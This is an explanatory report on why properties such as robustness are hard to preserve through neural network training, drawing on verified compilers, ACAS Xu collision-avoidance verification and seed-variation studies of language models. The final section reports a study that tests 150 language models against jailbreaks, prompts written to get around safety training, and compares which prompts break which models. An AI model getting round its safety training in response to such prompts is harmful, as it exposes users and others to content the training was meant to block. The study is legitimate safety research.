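# Why desired properties are hard to preserve through machine learning training

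## What preserving a property means in engineering and in machine learning

A development step preserves a property if, whenever the input has the property, the output must have it too. Engineers of critical software rely on such steps so that they can establish a property once, at the stage where it is easiest to examine, and count on it in the finished product. Machine learning involves a different kind of step, in which people choose the examples, the form of the model and a measure of error, and an optimisation procedure then works out the numbers inside the model. These numbers, which nobody writes directly, determine whether the model has the property its makers wanted.

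This matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that developers of conventional aircraft software control every line of code and, under the current standard, must trace each line to a requirement and each requirement to code. A trained model is a long arithmetic expression, and no requirement corresponds to any particular number in it. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) contrasts ordinary programs, which people build deductively by writing down the rules, with machine learning, which induces the rules from data.

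### A step with a guarantee: verified compilation

A *property* is a statement that a model's input-output behaviour either satisfies or violates, and the same definition serves for an ordinary program. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write such statements in the form

for all x: P(x) → Q(f(x))

where f is the model, P a condition on the input and Q a condition on the output. For a braking controller, P might be "the obstacle is less than ten metres away" and Q "the command is to brake". The words "for all" make this a strict demand. One input that meets P and yields an output outside Q is enough to violate the property, however well the controller behaves the rest of the time.

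Compilers are a good example of a step that preserves properties, and of what it takes to build one. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine code that a processor runs. A compiler bug can silently turn a correct program into an incorrect executable. *Context and motivations*, a page by the makers of the C compiler CompCert, describes how Yang and colleagues spent two and a half years testing compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs that the compilers' developers had not known about. An engineer who has proved something about the source code therefore cannot simply assume that it holds for the executable.

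CompCert closes the gap by proof. According to *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022), it is the first commercially available optimising compiler to be formally verified. Its central theorem is that if the compiler produces machine code C from a source program S without reporting an error, then whatever C observably does, S could have done too. Observable behaviour includes whether the program ends, whether it ends in an error, and all its input and output. It excludes running time and memory use, so a proof that the source program meets a deadline would not carry over to the machine code.

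Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, derives from this the kind of preservation that an engineer wants:

S ⊨ Spec ⇒ C ⊨ Spec

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", and Spec is any specification of acceptable observable behaviour. If the source program S satisfies Spec, so does the compiled code. The proof is complete before anyone writes S, and it covers all such specifications. CompCert translates programs in a series of passes, and its developers proved preservation separately for each of 13 passes. Two passes that each preserve a specification also preserve it when run in sequence, so the separate proofs combine into one for the whole chain.

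When the CompCert project wrote its page, about 90 per cent of the compiler's algorithms had proofs. The guarantee did not cover the rest, which included assembling and linking. The proofs still had a visible effect. Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert, and the early 2011 version was the only compiler they tested in which they could find no wrong-code errors.

The theorem is possible because the source program has a precise meaning, which defines the behaviour to preserve, and because the translation follows rules that people wrote and can reason about for all source programs at once.

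### Networks, weights, loss and data

A *neural network* is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called *weights*, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The *architecture* is the arrangement of the units, without specific values for the weights. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) call it a "model structure" in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*. In this report, f_w denotes the function that an architecture computes with weights w. An architecture can compute an enormous range of functions, and the choice of w determines which one.

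Training makes that choice from examples. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input x with the right answer y, such as a photograph of a road sign and the name of the sign. A *loss* function L measures how far the network's answer lies from y, and training looks for weights that make the average small:

w* = the w that minimises the average of L(f_w(x), y) over the training examples

The usual training procedure is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Engineers hold back other examples, the *test data*, to measure how well the network does on inputs it was not trained on. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the process into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Evidence that the model meets its requirements comes from verification,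 after the learning has finished.

A great deal of research on desired properties concerns one in particular, *local robustness*: the output stays the same, or nearly so, for every input within a stated distance of a given input x. With ε for the size of the input change and δ for the tolerated change in output, the property is

for all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ

The double bars measure distance. For images, a common choice is the largest change to any single pixel value. Flinkow and colleagues call this version of robustness standard robustness. They separate it from *classification robustness*, which applies to networks that sort inputs into classes and requires the correct label y for every x′ within ε of x. A network that gives the same output for every input is useless, but it has perfect standard robustness, with δ equal to zero.

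Test data cannot establish either version, because they contain finitely many points and the property covers every point in a neighbourhood, including inputs nobody has collected. Kuwajima and colleagues therefore have engineers check robustness separately, for example by generating altered versions of a data point and measuring how large the alteration can be before the answer changes.

### Why there is nothing to preserve

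If the trained network is C in S ⊨ Spec ⇒ C ⊨ Spec, it is not obvious what S should be.

The untrained network is not a suitable reference point for preservation. Its weights are arbitrary, commonly random numbers. An untrained classifier has not yet learned the right labels, so it lacks classification robustness. It may happen to have standard robustness, but ordinary training does nothing to preserve it. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, f_w(x) = w·x, which starts at w = 0, and a change of at most 0.1 in the input must move the output by at most 0.2. The output changes by |w| times the change in the input, so the requirement holds exactly when |w| ≤ 2, as it does at the start. Suppose the network is then trained on two examples, input 1 with answer 3 and input 2 with answer 6. The average squared error is 2.5(w − 3)², which is smallest at w = 3, so the requirement fails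 even though the optimisation has worked perfectly. Had the answers been 1 and 2, the same procedure would have ended at w = 1 and the network would have been robust.

Fitting the training data does not guarantee that a network has the desired property. The data are the closest thing machine learning has to a source text, and Ashmore and colleagues regard them as an encoding of the requirements. But the loss is an average over a finite sample, while the property must hold for all inputs of some kind. A network can therefore fit every example and still give wrong answers on inputs very close to each one. Flinkow and colleagues note that networks frequently fail to satisfy properties of interest after training.

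Some of the requirement is also lost before training begins. Vidot and colleagues give the example of runway detection. Nobody can define in words, or in a conventional model, every way a runway may look across all weather, light and sensor conditions, so engineers collect images, perhaps millions of them, and hope that these will complete the specification. Whether the images represent flight conditions well enough is a separate question.

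Before training, engineers have a set of requirements, a data set and a loss that stand for the property, and an architecture that does not yet have it. As Kuwajima and colleagues put it, engineers cannot design the training but can design the training data. This lets them influence the result, but it does not prove that the result will have the property. Francobaldi, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, concludes that purely data-driven systems are inherently unable to formally guarantee additional properties, because the data are often scarce and noisy and the common training algorithms are heuristic. This seems right for training that does not constrain the weights, except for properties that the form of the network already guarantees.

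Some learning systems can be proved to keep a property as they change. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) studies software agents whose plans are finite-state automata, which are diagrams of states with permitted transitions between them. An agent starts with a verified plan and adapts it by small operations, such as deleting a transition or moving a condition from one transition to another. Gordon proved that some operations preserve certain classes of property, by reasoning about which states and actions the altered plan can reach. Counterexamples show that other operations can break a property, so the agent has to verify the plan again after using them. One of Gordon's incremental algorithms did this up to half a billion times faster than standard verification. These agents start with a plan that already has the property, and the changes they make are simple enough to prove things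 about. Training from scratch lacks both. A step of gradient descent can alter every weight in a network at once, and there is no general theorem of this kind for such steps.

There is some evidence that ordinary training also lets go of useful features that appear along the way. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) is a study of image networks such as *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026)

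In the main example, ResNet-18, the layers nearest the input responded most similarly to clean and corrupted images early in the run. The proposed explanation is that training fails to keep these patterns as it converges on clean images. The measurements are suggestive at most, because they concern internal layers and not a formal property of the output.

### Every weight setting that training can reach

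Unrestricted training guarantees a property only if the property holds for every weight setting that training can reach. In the one-weight network, f_w(0) = 0 for every w, so no data set or loss can produce a network that violates this property. Robustness is not guaranteed, because training can reach w = 3, where the network is not robust. Training has to produce a property like robustness, and somebody has to check afterwards that it did.

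Which weights training can reach depends on what is held fixed. If the data, the starting weights, the order of the examples and every other setting are fixed, a fully deterministic run ends at one weight setting, and the criterion concerns a single network. Except in cases as simple as w·x, nobody can generally tell which network that will be without running the training, so applying the criterion means checking the finished model. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend recording the initial parameters, learning rates and random seeds, which makes a run reproducible but does not make its result predictable. To prove something before training, an engineer can work with a larger set that certainly contains the reachable weights. The simplest such set is all the weights the architecture permits.

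### Proof before training and proof after it

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from a French working group of manufacturers and research institutes, distinguishes two ways to guarantee a property mathematically. In *a priori provability*, or provability by design, the engineer translates the property into a constraint on the model. The engineer must show that any model meeting the constraint has the property and that this model meets the constraint. In *a posteriori provability*, the engineer verifies the property on the model after training.

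A Lipschitz bound illustrates the a priori route. A function has Lipschitz bound K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. An input change of at most ε then moves the output by at most Kε, so any network with Kε ≤ δ has standard robustness at every input. One must still show that the network satisfies the bound. Delseny and colleagues mention two ways to impose it during training, which are building it into the layers and adding a penalty to the loss. Only the first can meet the criterion that the property hold for every reachable setting of the weights. A penalty makes training less likely to produce steep functions but doesn't rule them out, so a network trained that way still needs a check at the end.

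Design constraints can also reduce accuracy. Confining w to the range from −2 to 2 makes the one-weight network robust whatever the data. But when the network is trained on the answers 3 and 6, it ends at w = 2 and gets both examples wrong.

The a posteriori route has a counterpart in compiler engineering. Leroy contrasts the verified compiler with *translation validation*, which leaves the compiler unproved and uses a separate program, the validator, to compare each piece of compiled code with its source. If the validator is proved correct, the guarantee is as strong as a verified compiler's. The validator must sometimes reject good code, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether compiled code matches its source. Similarly, Delseny and colleagues describe network verifiers that over-approximate a network's behaviour near an input. These never confirm a false property, but they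 can fail to confirm a true one. Unlike a validator, a network verifier has no source program to compare against, so it can check only the properties that somebody wrote down. Delseny and colleagues also identify scale as a major problem, since most of the methods they surveyed in 2021 worked on small networks.

Engineers can combine the two routes. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies both to models that use decision trees to predict the sideways ground movement earthquakes can cause. The procedure starts with a model trained only for accuracy. A solver searches for violations of physical requirements and returns counterexamples, the engineer adds constraints or retrains the model, and the solver runs again. Some constraints forced the output to move in only one direction as a given input rose, and these ensured that the model met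 the one requirement of that form. The model still violated three other requirements, which involved thresholds and compound conditions, and these violations would have gone unnoticed without the second verification.

A proof about a finished model applies to that model's weights. Once training ends, engineers can again preserve properties in the conventional sense. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which an aircraft implementation keeps the trained model's properties. If further training changes the weights, the engineer has to verify the new model. The exception is a property that holds for every weight setting the architecture permits, which needs no new proof as long as the architecture and its constraints stay the same.

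## A collision-avoidance table replaced by a trained network

The engineers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, first computed a table of the best manoeuvre in every situation they had modelled, and later trained neural networks to imitate it. The table can therefore serve as the source program S in S ⊨ Spec ⇒ C ⊨ Spec. One can check whether the table has a property and whether the networks still have it. Most trained networks have no earlier artefact like this.

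### The table

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no avoiding turn needed), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven inputs, five of which describe the encounter seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

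The engineers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities and each outcome has a penalty or reward. Dynamic programming works back from the outcomes to give every action in every situation a score that accounts for all later consequences. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly shrank it by a factor of 180, to 120 million points with five scores each. In flight, the system rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point and reads the scores there.

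The smaller table still needs over 2 GB, which is too much for existing certified avionics. Modern hardware could hold it, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and Julian and colleagues wanted something below about 120 MB. They tried decision trees of up to 100 MB, but these gave a different advisory from the table at more than 6 per cent of the grid points. A neural network with about 600,000 weights took up 2.4 MB and differed from the table at 2.02 per cent of the points.

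### A loss that favours the right ranking

An ordinary squared-error loss would have trained the network to reproduce the scores, but the choice of advisory in flight depends mostly on which score is best. Suppose the table gives a left turn a score of 10 and "clear of conflict" a 9, with higher scores better. A network that outputs 9.4 and 9.6 picks the wrong advisory, while one that outputs 10.6 and 8.4 picks the right one. Both networks have the same squared error because each of their scores is off by 0.6.

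Training the network only to name the best advisory would have solved this problem and created another. The system needs the scores themselves, because it averages them over several possible positions of the intruder when its sensors are uncertain, and combines them when there are several intruders. Julian and colleagues therefore kept the squared error and made it asymmetric. With e for the network's score minus the table's, the penalty for each advisory is

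k·e², where k = 4c if the advisory is the table's best and e < 0; k = c if it is not the best and e > 0; k = 1 otherwise

with c greater than 1. The factor of four balances the single best advisory against the four others. In the example, the wrong ranking now costs 1.8c and the right one 0.72. The change had a large effect. With plain squared error, the network kept the table's turning advisories 72 to 74 per cent of the time, and with the asymmetric loss 90 to 94 per cent.

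In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network did slightly better than the table, with 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.55. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smooth interpolation between grid points. But the network took 50 times as long to run, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. The first set of 45 did worse than an updated table, with 1.85 near collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.47. Two changes to the training brought the figure down to 1.45. One removed an abrupt penalty from the training scores and added it back by formula afterwards, and the other made the loss account for adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight. The engineers could influence the collision rate through training, but they had to train and simulate each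 version to find out what the rate was.

### What a small average error leaves open

An error rate of 2.02 per cent on 120 million grid points is about 2.4 million wrong advisories. The rate alone does not show where the errors are, and at most grid points there is nothing to avoid. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the widely studied 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables at 92 to 99 per cent of points where the advisory was "clear of conflict", but at only 57 to 70 per cent of points where it was a turn. These tables have more grid points than the one Julian and colleagues describe, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between versions. Even so, the comparison shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of a safety system.

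Perfect agreement on the grid would not be enough either. A table read by rounding gives every real-valued input the answer of some grid point, so checking finitely many entries settles a property for a whole region. A network computes a fresh value at every input, and the loss never measures it between the grid points. Take a single input x with grid points at 0 and 1, and let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the function that the units in these networks apply. The expression

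h(x) = ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)

is zero everywhere except between 0.4 and 0.6, where it rises to 0.1 and falls again. Adding 1,000·h(x) to one of a network's scores leaves the loss exactly as it was and shifts that score by 100 at x = 0.5, easily enough to change the advisory. Training may never produce such a spike, but a low loss does not exclude one.

### What Reluplex checked

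Ruling out such cases requires a method that covers all inputs at once. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a verifier called Reluplex and applied it to 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks trained on an early version of the table. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU units.

Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. If we knew whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero, the network would reduce to linear equations, which the standard simplex algorithm can handle. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex extends simplex by temporarily allowing a unit's output not to match its input during the search. It repairs these mismatches one by one and splits the problem into two cases only when the same unit has needed repair five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property, on the grid or off it. Katz and colleagues also proved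 that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

They tested ten properties, φ1 to φ10. In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1: intruder distant and much slower; the clear-of-conflict score stays below a fixed limit | 45 | holds in 41, 4 timed out | 110 |
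| φ2: same situation; clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | holds in 1, fails in 35 | 23 |
| φ3: intruder close ahead and approaching; never clear of conflict | 42 | holds in all | 8 |
| φ4: intruder close ahead, moving away but slower; never clear of conflict | 42 | holds in all | 3 |
| φ5: intruder near, approaching from the left; strong right | 1 | holds | 5 |
| φ6: intruder sufficiently far away; clear of conflict | 1 | holds | 50 |
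| φ7: large vertical separation; never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| φ8: large vertical separation after a weak left; clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | fails | 11 |
| φ9: intruder nearby after a weak right; strong left | 1 | holds | 28 |
| φ10: intruder far away; clear of conflict | 1 | holds | 6 |

The listed times add up to about ten days, excluding runs that timed out. Katz and colleagues judged the failures of φ2 acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. For φ8, however, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. This confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already shown, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network.

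Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on their tables and found that φ8 holds in the table for a previous weak left. φ3 to φ7, φ9 and φ10 also hold in the tables for the previous advisories that the network tests covered, although φ5 and φ7 fail in some of the other tables. φ1 and φ2 fail in three of the five tables, but this is harder to interpret because both properties concern scores and the check used only the chosen advisory. Allowing for possible differences between table versions, φ8 is a clear example of a property that the table had and training lost. The networks that satisfy φ3 and φ4 show that training can also keep a property. Nothing in the loss distinguished φ8 from φ3, and a verifier was needed to find out which of them the networks had kept.

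Katz and colleagues also tested one network's local robustness at five arbitrary inputs and found that it varied. At three inputs, they proved that no change of up to 0.1 in any input value altered the advisory. At the other two, the network was robust to changes of 0.025 but not of 0.05. A single proof took between one second and four hours.

### Faster verifiers, and aircraft that move

Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so its results were not strictly guaranteed, as Katz and colleagues acknowledged. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) found that two of the 35 violations of φ2 were rounding errors and that those two networks satisfy the property. Its verifier, ReluVal, computes a range that must contain the network's output for every input in a box, always rounding the range outwards. If the range is too wide to settle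 the property, ReluVal cuts the box in half and tries again. This works well for networks with only five inputs, like these. For φ6, it cut the time from 61 hours to 47 seconds, and it finished φ7 in under three hours, where Reluplex had run for a day without an answer. Neurify, the verifier in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), was on average another 20 times faster.

The ten properties then became a standard benchmark. In the 2023 neural network verification competition, tools had to check the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, which made 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each (*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, 2023). Wrong answers from the tools remained a concern. In the 2024 competition, a tool earned 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for an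 incorrect one (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024).

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft respond. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Working backwards from collisions, they usually found, within a minute, a path that began at a safe starting position. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back in. Random simulation is poor at finding such cases. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches of 1.5 million simulations found no collisions,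 and the average was 0.07 per batch.

Training may not have caused these collisions, since even a network that imitates its table perfectly will be unsafe if the table is unsafe. Bak and Tran did not run the table in the same encounters. One of the collisions happened because a slow drone began to turn too late, and they suggest that a longer operating range might fix it, which would be a change to the system's design.

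They did prove safety for a restricted version, in which the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the system rounds the inputs to grid points before running a network. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Rounding makes the set of possible inputs finite, so a network of any size or architecture can be checked by running it on every one. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had already proposed this method for checking single advisories, on a grid that included the table's own points.

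### Safety Nets: storing the network's mistakes

Safety Nets rely on the fact that running a network on every grid point gives a complete list of its errors there, which can then be corrected. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks to choose the table's best advisory, ran them on every grid point, and stored each point where a network was wrong together with the correct answer. In operation, the system rounds the input to the nearest grid point and runs the network only if that point has no stored correction. The combined system therefore agrees with the full table at every grid point. This is true even if the network is badly trained, though the list of corrections is then longer.

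An earlier version, from 2021, worked on boxes instead of points. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, a verifier checked whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box, and the system stored the table's entries for every box where the verifier could not confirm agreement. That gave a guarantee between the grid points without rounding, but only for one altitude condition and one pair of speeds.

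The 2026 work used two simplified open-source systems, so it did not use the full ACAS Xu either. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) had created them in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* because some of the real systems were not public. HCAS gives horizontal advisories. It has 40 networks with three inputs each and fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. VCAS gives vertical advisories and has nine networks with four inputs each.

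| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |

The systems are fast, taking under 50 microseconds per advisory on an ordinary processor, but their memory use is a weakness. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for the ACAS Xu table, but that table covers far more situations and stores a score for every advisory, while their networks output only the choice. A plain array with one byte per grid point would hold all the VCAS advisories in about 35 MiB and the HCAS advisories in about 2 MiB, in both cases less than the Safety Net uses. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a tighter encoding of the corrections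 would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB. Rounding is another drawback, because it gives up the smooth interpolation that Julian and colleagues credited for their network's better results in simulation.

Boniol and colleagues avoided training. They converted each of five 944 MB tables into a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests the grid position bit by bit and merges branches that lead to the same result. The compiled diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, and the researchers checked the generated code for every table entry. The conversion preserves every property of the table's advisories but discards the scores, so the diagrams can't yet handle encounters with several intruders.

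Safety Nets and decision diagrams both need a complete table of right answers, and a Safety Net also requires running the network on every entry. Each additional input multiplies the number of entries. An HCAS network has 53,792, from 32 distances, 41 directions and 41 headings. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification, with variable speeds and longer ranges, would need about 1.2 billion per network. That may still be feasible, but a small 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ images to check.

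## What the engineer sets and what gradient descent decides

Engineers don't have a complete table of right answers for correcting an image network or a language model, so its behavior on inputs outside its training data depends on the weights that training happens to reach.

### One step of the procedure

Most networks learn by *stochastic gradient descent* or a variant of it. The update rule is

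w ← w − η·g, where g = the average of ∇L(f_w(x), y) over a batch of examples

The gradient ∇L contains one slope per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if only that weight increased. The engineer picks the learning rate η, a small positive number.

At each step, the computer draws a random batch of examples, runs the network on them and averages the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to find the slope of the loss for each weight, and subtracts η times that slope from the weight. "Stochastic" refers to the random batches, which take much less computation than using all the data. The step depends only on the current weights and batch. If the loss has no term for robustness, the step is calculated without regard to it.

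### Two weights and one example

If we train the model f_w(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on a single example, the input (1, 1) with the answer 2, the squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Its slope with respect to each weight is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2). The error is zero for every pair of weights that adds up to 2.

If training starts at (0, 0) with η = 0.1, the output is 0, the loss is 4 and both slopes are −4. The first step therefore moves the weights to (0.4, 0.4), where the output is 0.8 and the loss is 1.44. The second step moves them to (0.64, 0.64). Each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining error, so the weights approach (1, 1).

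If training starts at (3, −3) instead, the output is again 0 and both slopes are again −4, so the first step leads to (3.4, −2.6). This run approaches (4, −2). Each step adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them never changes. The starting difference therefore determines where on the line of zero-loss pairs the run ends.

If each input may shift by up to 0.1 in either direction, the output can move by up to 0.1 × (|w₁| + |w₂|). This is 0.2 at (1, 1) and 0.6 at (4, −2), so only the run that ends at (1, 1) meets a limit of 0.2. Both runs have the same loss at every step. The models would also match on test data if the two inputs were always equal, as in the training example, because both would output twice the common value. On the input (1, 0), however, the model at (1, 1) outputs 1 and the model at (4, −2) outputs 4.

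Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent reaches the zero-loss pair with the smallest sum of squares, although the loss has no term that penalizes large weights. A training procedure's tendency to reach some equally good solutions rather than others is called its *implicit bias*.

The engineer has several ways to change the result:

| Setting | Effect in the two-weight example |
|---|---|
| Data | A second example, the input (1, 0) with the answer 1, leaves (1, 1) as the only pair with zero loss |
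| Loss | A small penalty on w₁² + w₂² brings every run to equal weights just below 1 |
| Architecture | A model with one shared weight, w·(x₁ + x₂), has zero loss only at w = 1 |
| Optimiser | Steps three times as large for w₁ take the run from (3, −3) to (4.5, −2.5) |
| Learning rate | Below 0.5 the error shrinks, and above 0.5 it grows with every step |
| Starting weights | (0, 0) leads to (1, 1), and (3, −3) leads to (4, −2) |
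| Stopping point | A run from (0, 0) that stops after one step answers 0.8 |

These settings determine the path the weights take, the pair of values they end at and the features the model relies on, though no one chooses any of these. At (1, 1) the model gives both inputs equal weight, while at (4, −2) it relies heavily on x₁ and subtracts twice x₂.

The engineer has control here, in the sense that they can pick settings and know in advance that the result will have the desired property. The changes to the data, the loss and the architecture would each secure the limit of 0.2 from any starting point, and a few lines of algebra prove this before training begins. This assumes that the limit is compatible with the task. If the right answer for (1, 0) were 4, only (4, −2) would fit both examples, and the limit would rule it out. Influence is weaker than control, and requires only that different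 settings give different results. In a large network the engineer clearly has influence, but nobody can do the algebra needed to know in advance that the result will have the property.

### The same thing in large networks

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) gave this problem its usual name. A training pipeline is *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models can behave very differently in use, though developers often treat them as interchangeable.

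One of the paper's illustrations, a simple epidemic model, resembles the two-weight example. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the duration of infection D. While almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so one can estimate only this difference from early case counts. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both β = 0.2 with a ten-day infection and β = 0.6 with a two-day infection. The standard equations put about 15 per cent of the population ill at the peak in the first case and about 1.5 per cent in the second.

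The experiments with real networks varied only the *random seed*, the number that starts the random number generator and so determines, among other things, the starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, so the networks differed considerably in how well they handled this kind of damage, which the ordinary test did not reveal.

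In another experiment, researchers pretrained BERT, an early language model, with five seeds and then fine-tuned each version with 20 more. The correlation between gender and the models' treatment of occupations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. In a medical example, networks that graded retinal photographs from familiar cameras equally well differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

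These results show that a property outside the loss can vary widely among models that fit equally well. They do not concern local robustness in the strict sense, because pixelation is only one kind of input change and accuracy on pixelated images is an average. The results are also from 2020, and the models are small by current standards. More weights might leave more room for variation, while much more data might remove it.

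### Language models trained again from a new seed

Pretraining a language model many times is expensive, and the most systematic evidence is recent. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the runs used the same text and settings but different seeds, which changed the starting weights and the contents of each batch.

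By ordinary measures, training was quite predictable. Accuracy was similar across seeds at each size, and the models went through the same phases of learning at about the same time. Individual answers were less consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

On two tests of multiple-choice science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. If there are four options and the models choose each one equally often, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions. Two models with the same score can therefore answer quite different sets of questions correctly.

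Two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in the loss and unusually low final scores. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for early warnings in statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread. Taken over a whole run, these statistics explained 99 per cent of the variation in final performance at that size, but a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. So an engineer who kept the settings and changed the seed had to wait for most of the run to know whether even overall accuracy would turn out well.

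The study also gives a reason to be cautious about the BERT result. Its measurements of gender bias varied a great deal between seeds, which it attributes to small and unreliable tests rather than to real differences between the models. The 2020 experiments used other measurements, but some of their variation may have had the same cause.

Two runs can move apart even while their loss is falling. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five seeds at each size from the same collection. A language model gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the paper measured how much these probabilities differed between seeds. For about the first 16 steps, all the models gave every word nearly the same probability. By about step 256, they had learned how common each word is and closely resembled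 each other. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they started to use the context and moved sharply apart, although the loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly grew more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

The convergence of the larger models is evidence that scale does not always make underspecification worse, but it was uneven. Models agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", while their predictions of rare words differed more after training than before. A requirement about unusual inputs would therefore apply to the inputs where the choice of seed matters most.

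In models with more than a billion weights, some results vary much more between seeds than others. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, was relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a preliminary training stage on artificial data, using three seeds at 3 billion weights. The stage changed results in every category of practical task in the same direction for all three seeds. On a grammar benchmark, its overall effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a benefit or a harm.

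### How often a property fails, and where

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, ran the most direct test of whether a wanted property follows from the settings. The property was that a model refuses harmful requests, and the test used *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The researchers took 25 pretraining data sets, with three pretraining seeds for each, and gave all 75 resulting models the same safety training with two further seeds. That made 150 models of a billion weights each. They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 prompts, recorded how often it failed to refuse, and compared the models prompt by prompt. After a correction for sampling noise, the average correlations were:

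| What two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, different safety-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same data, different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

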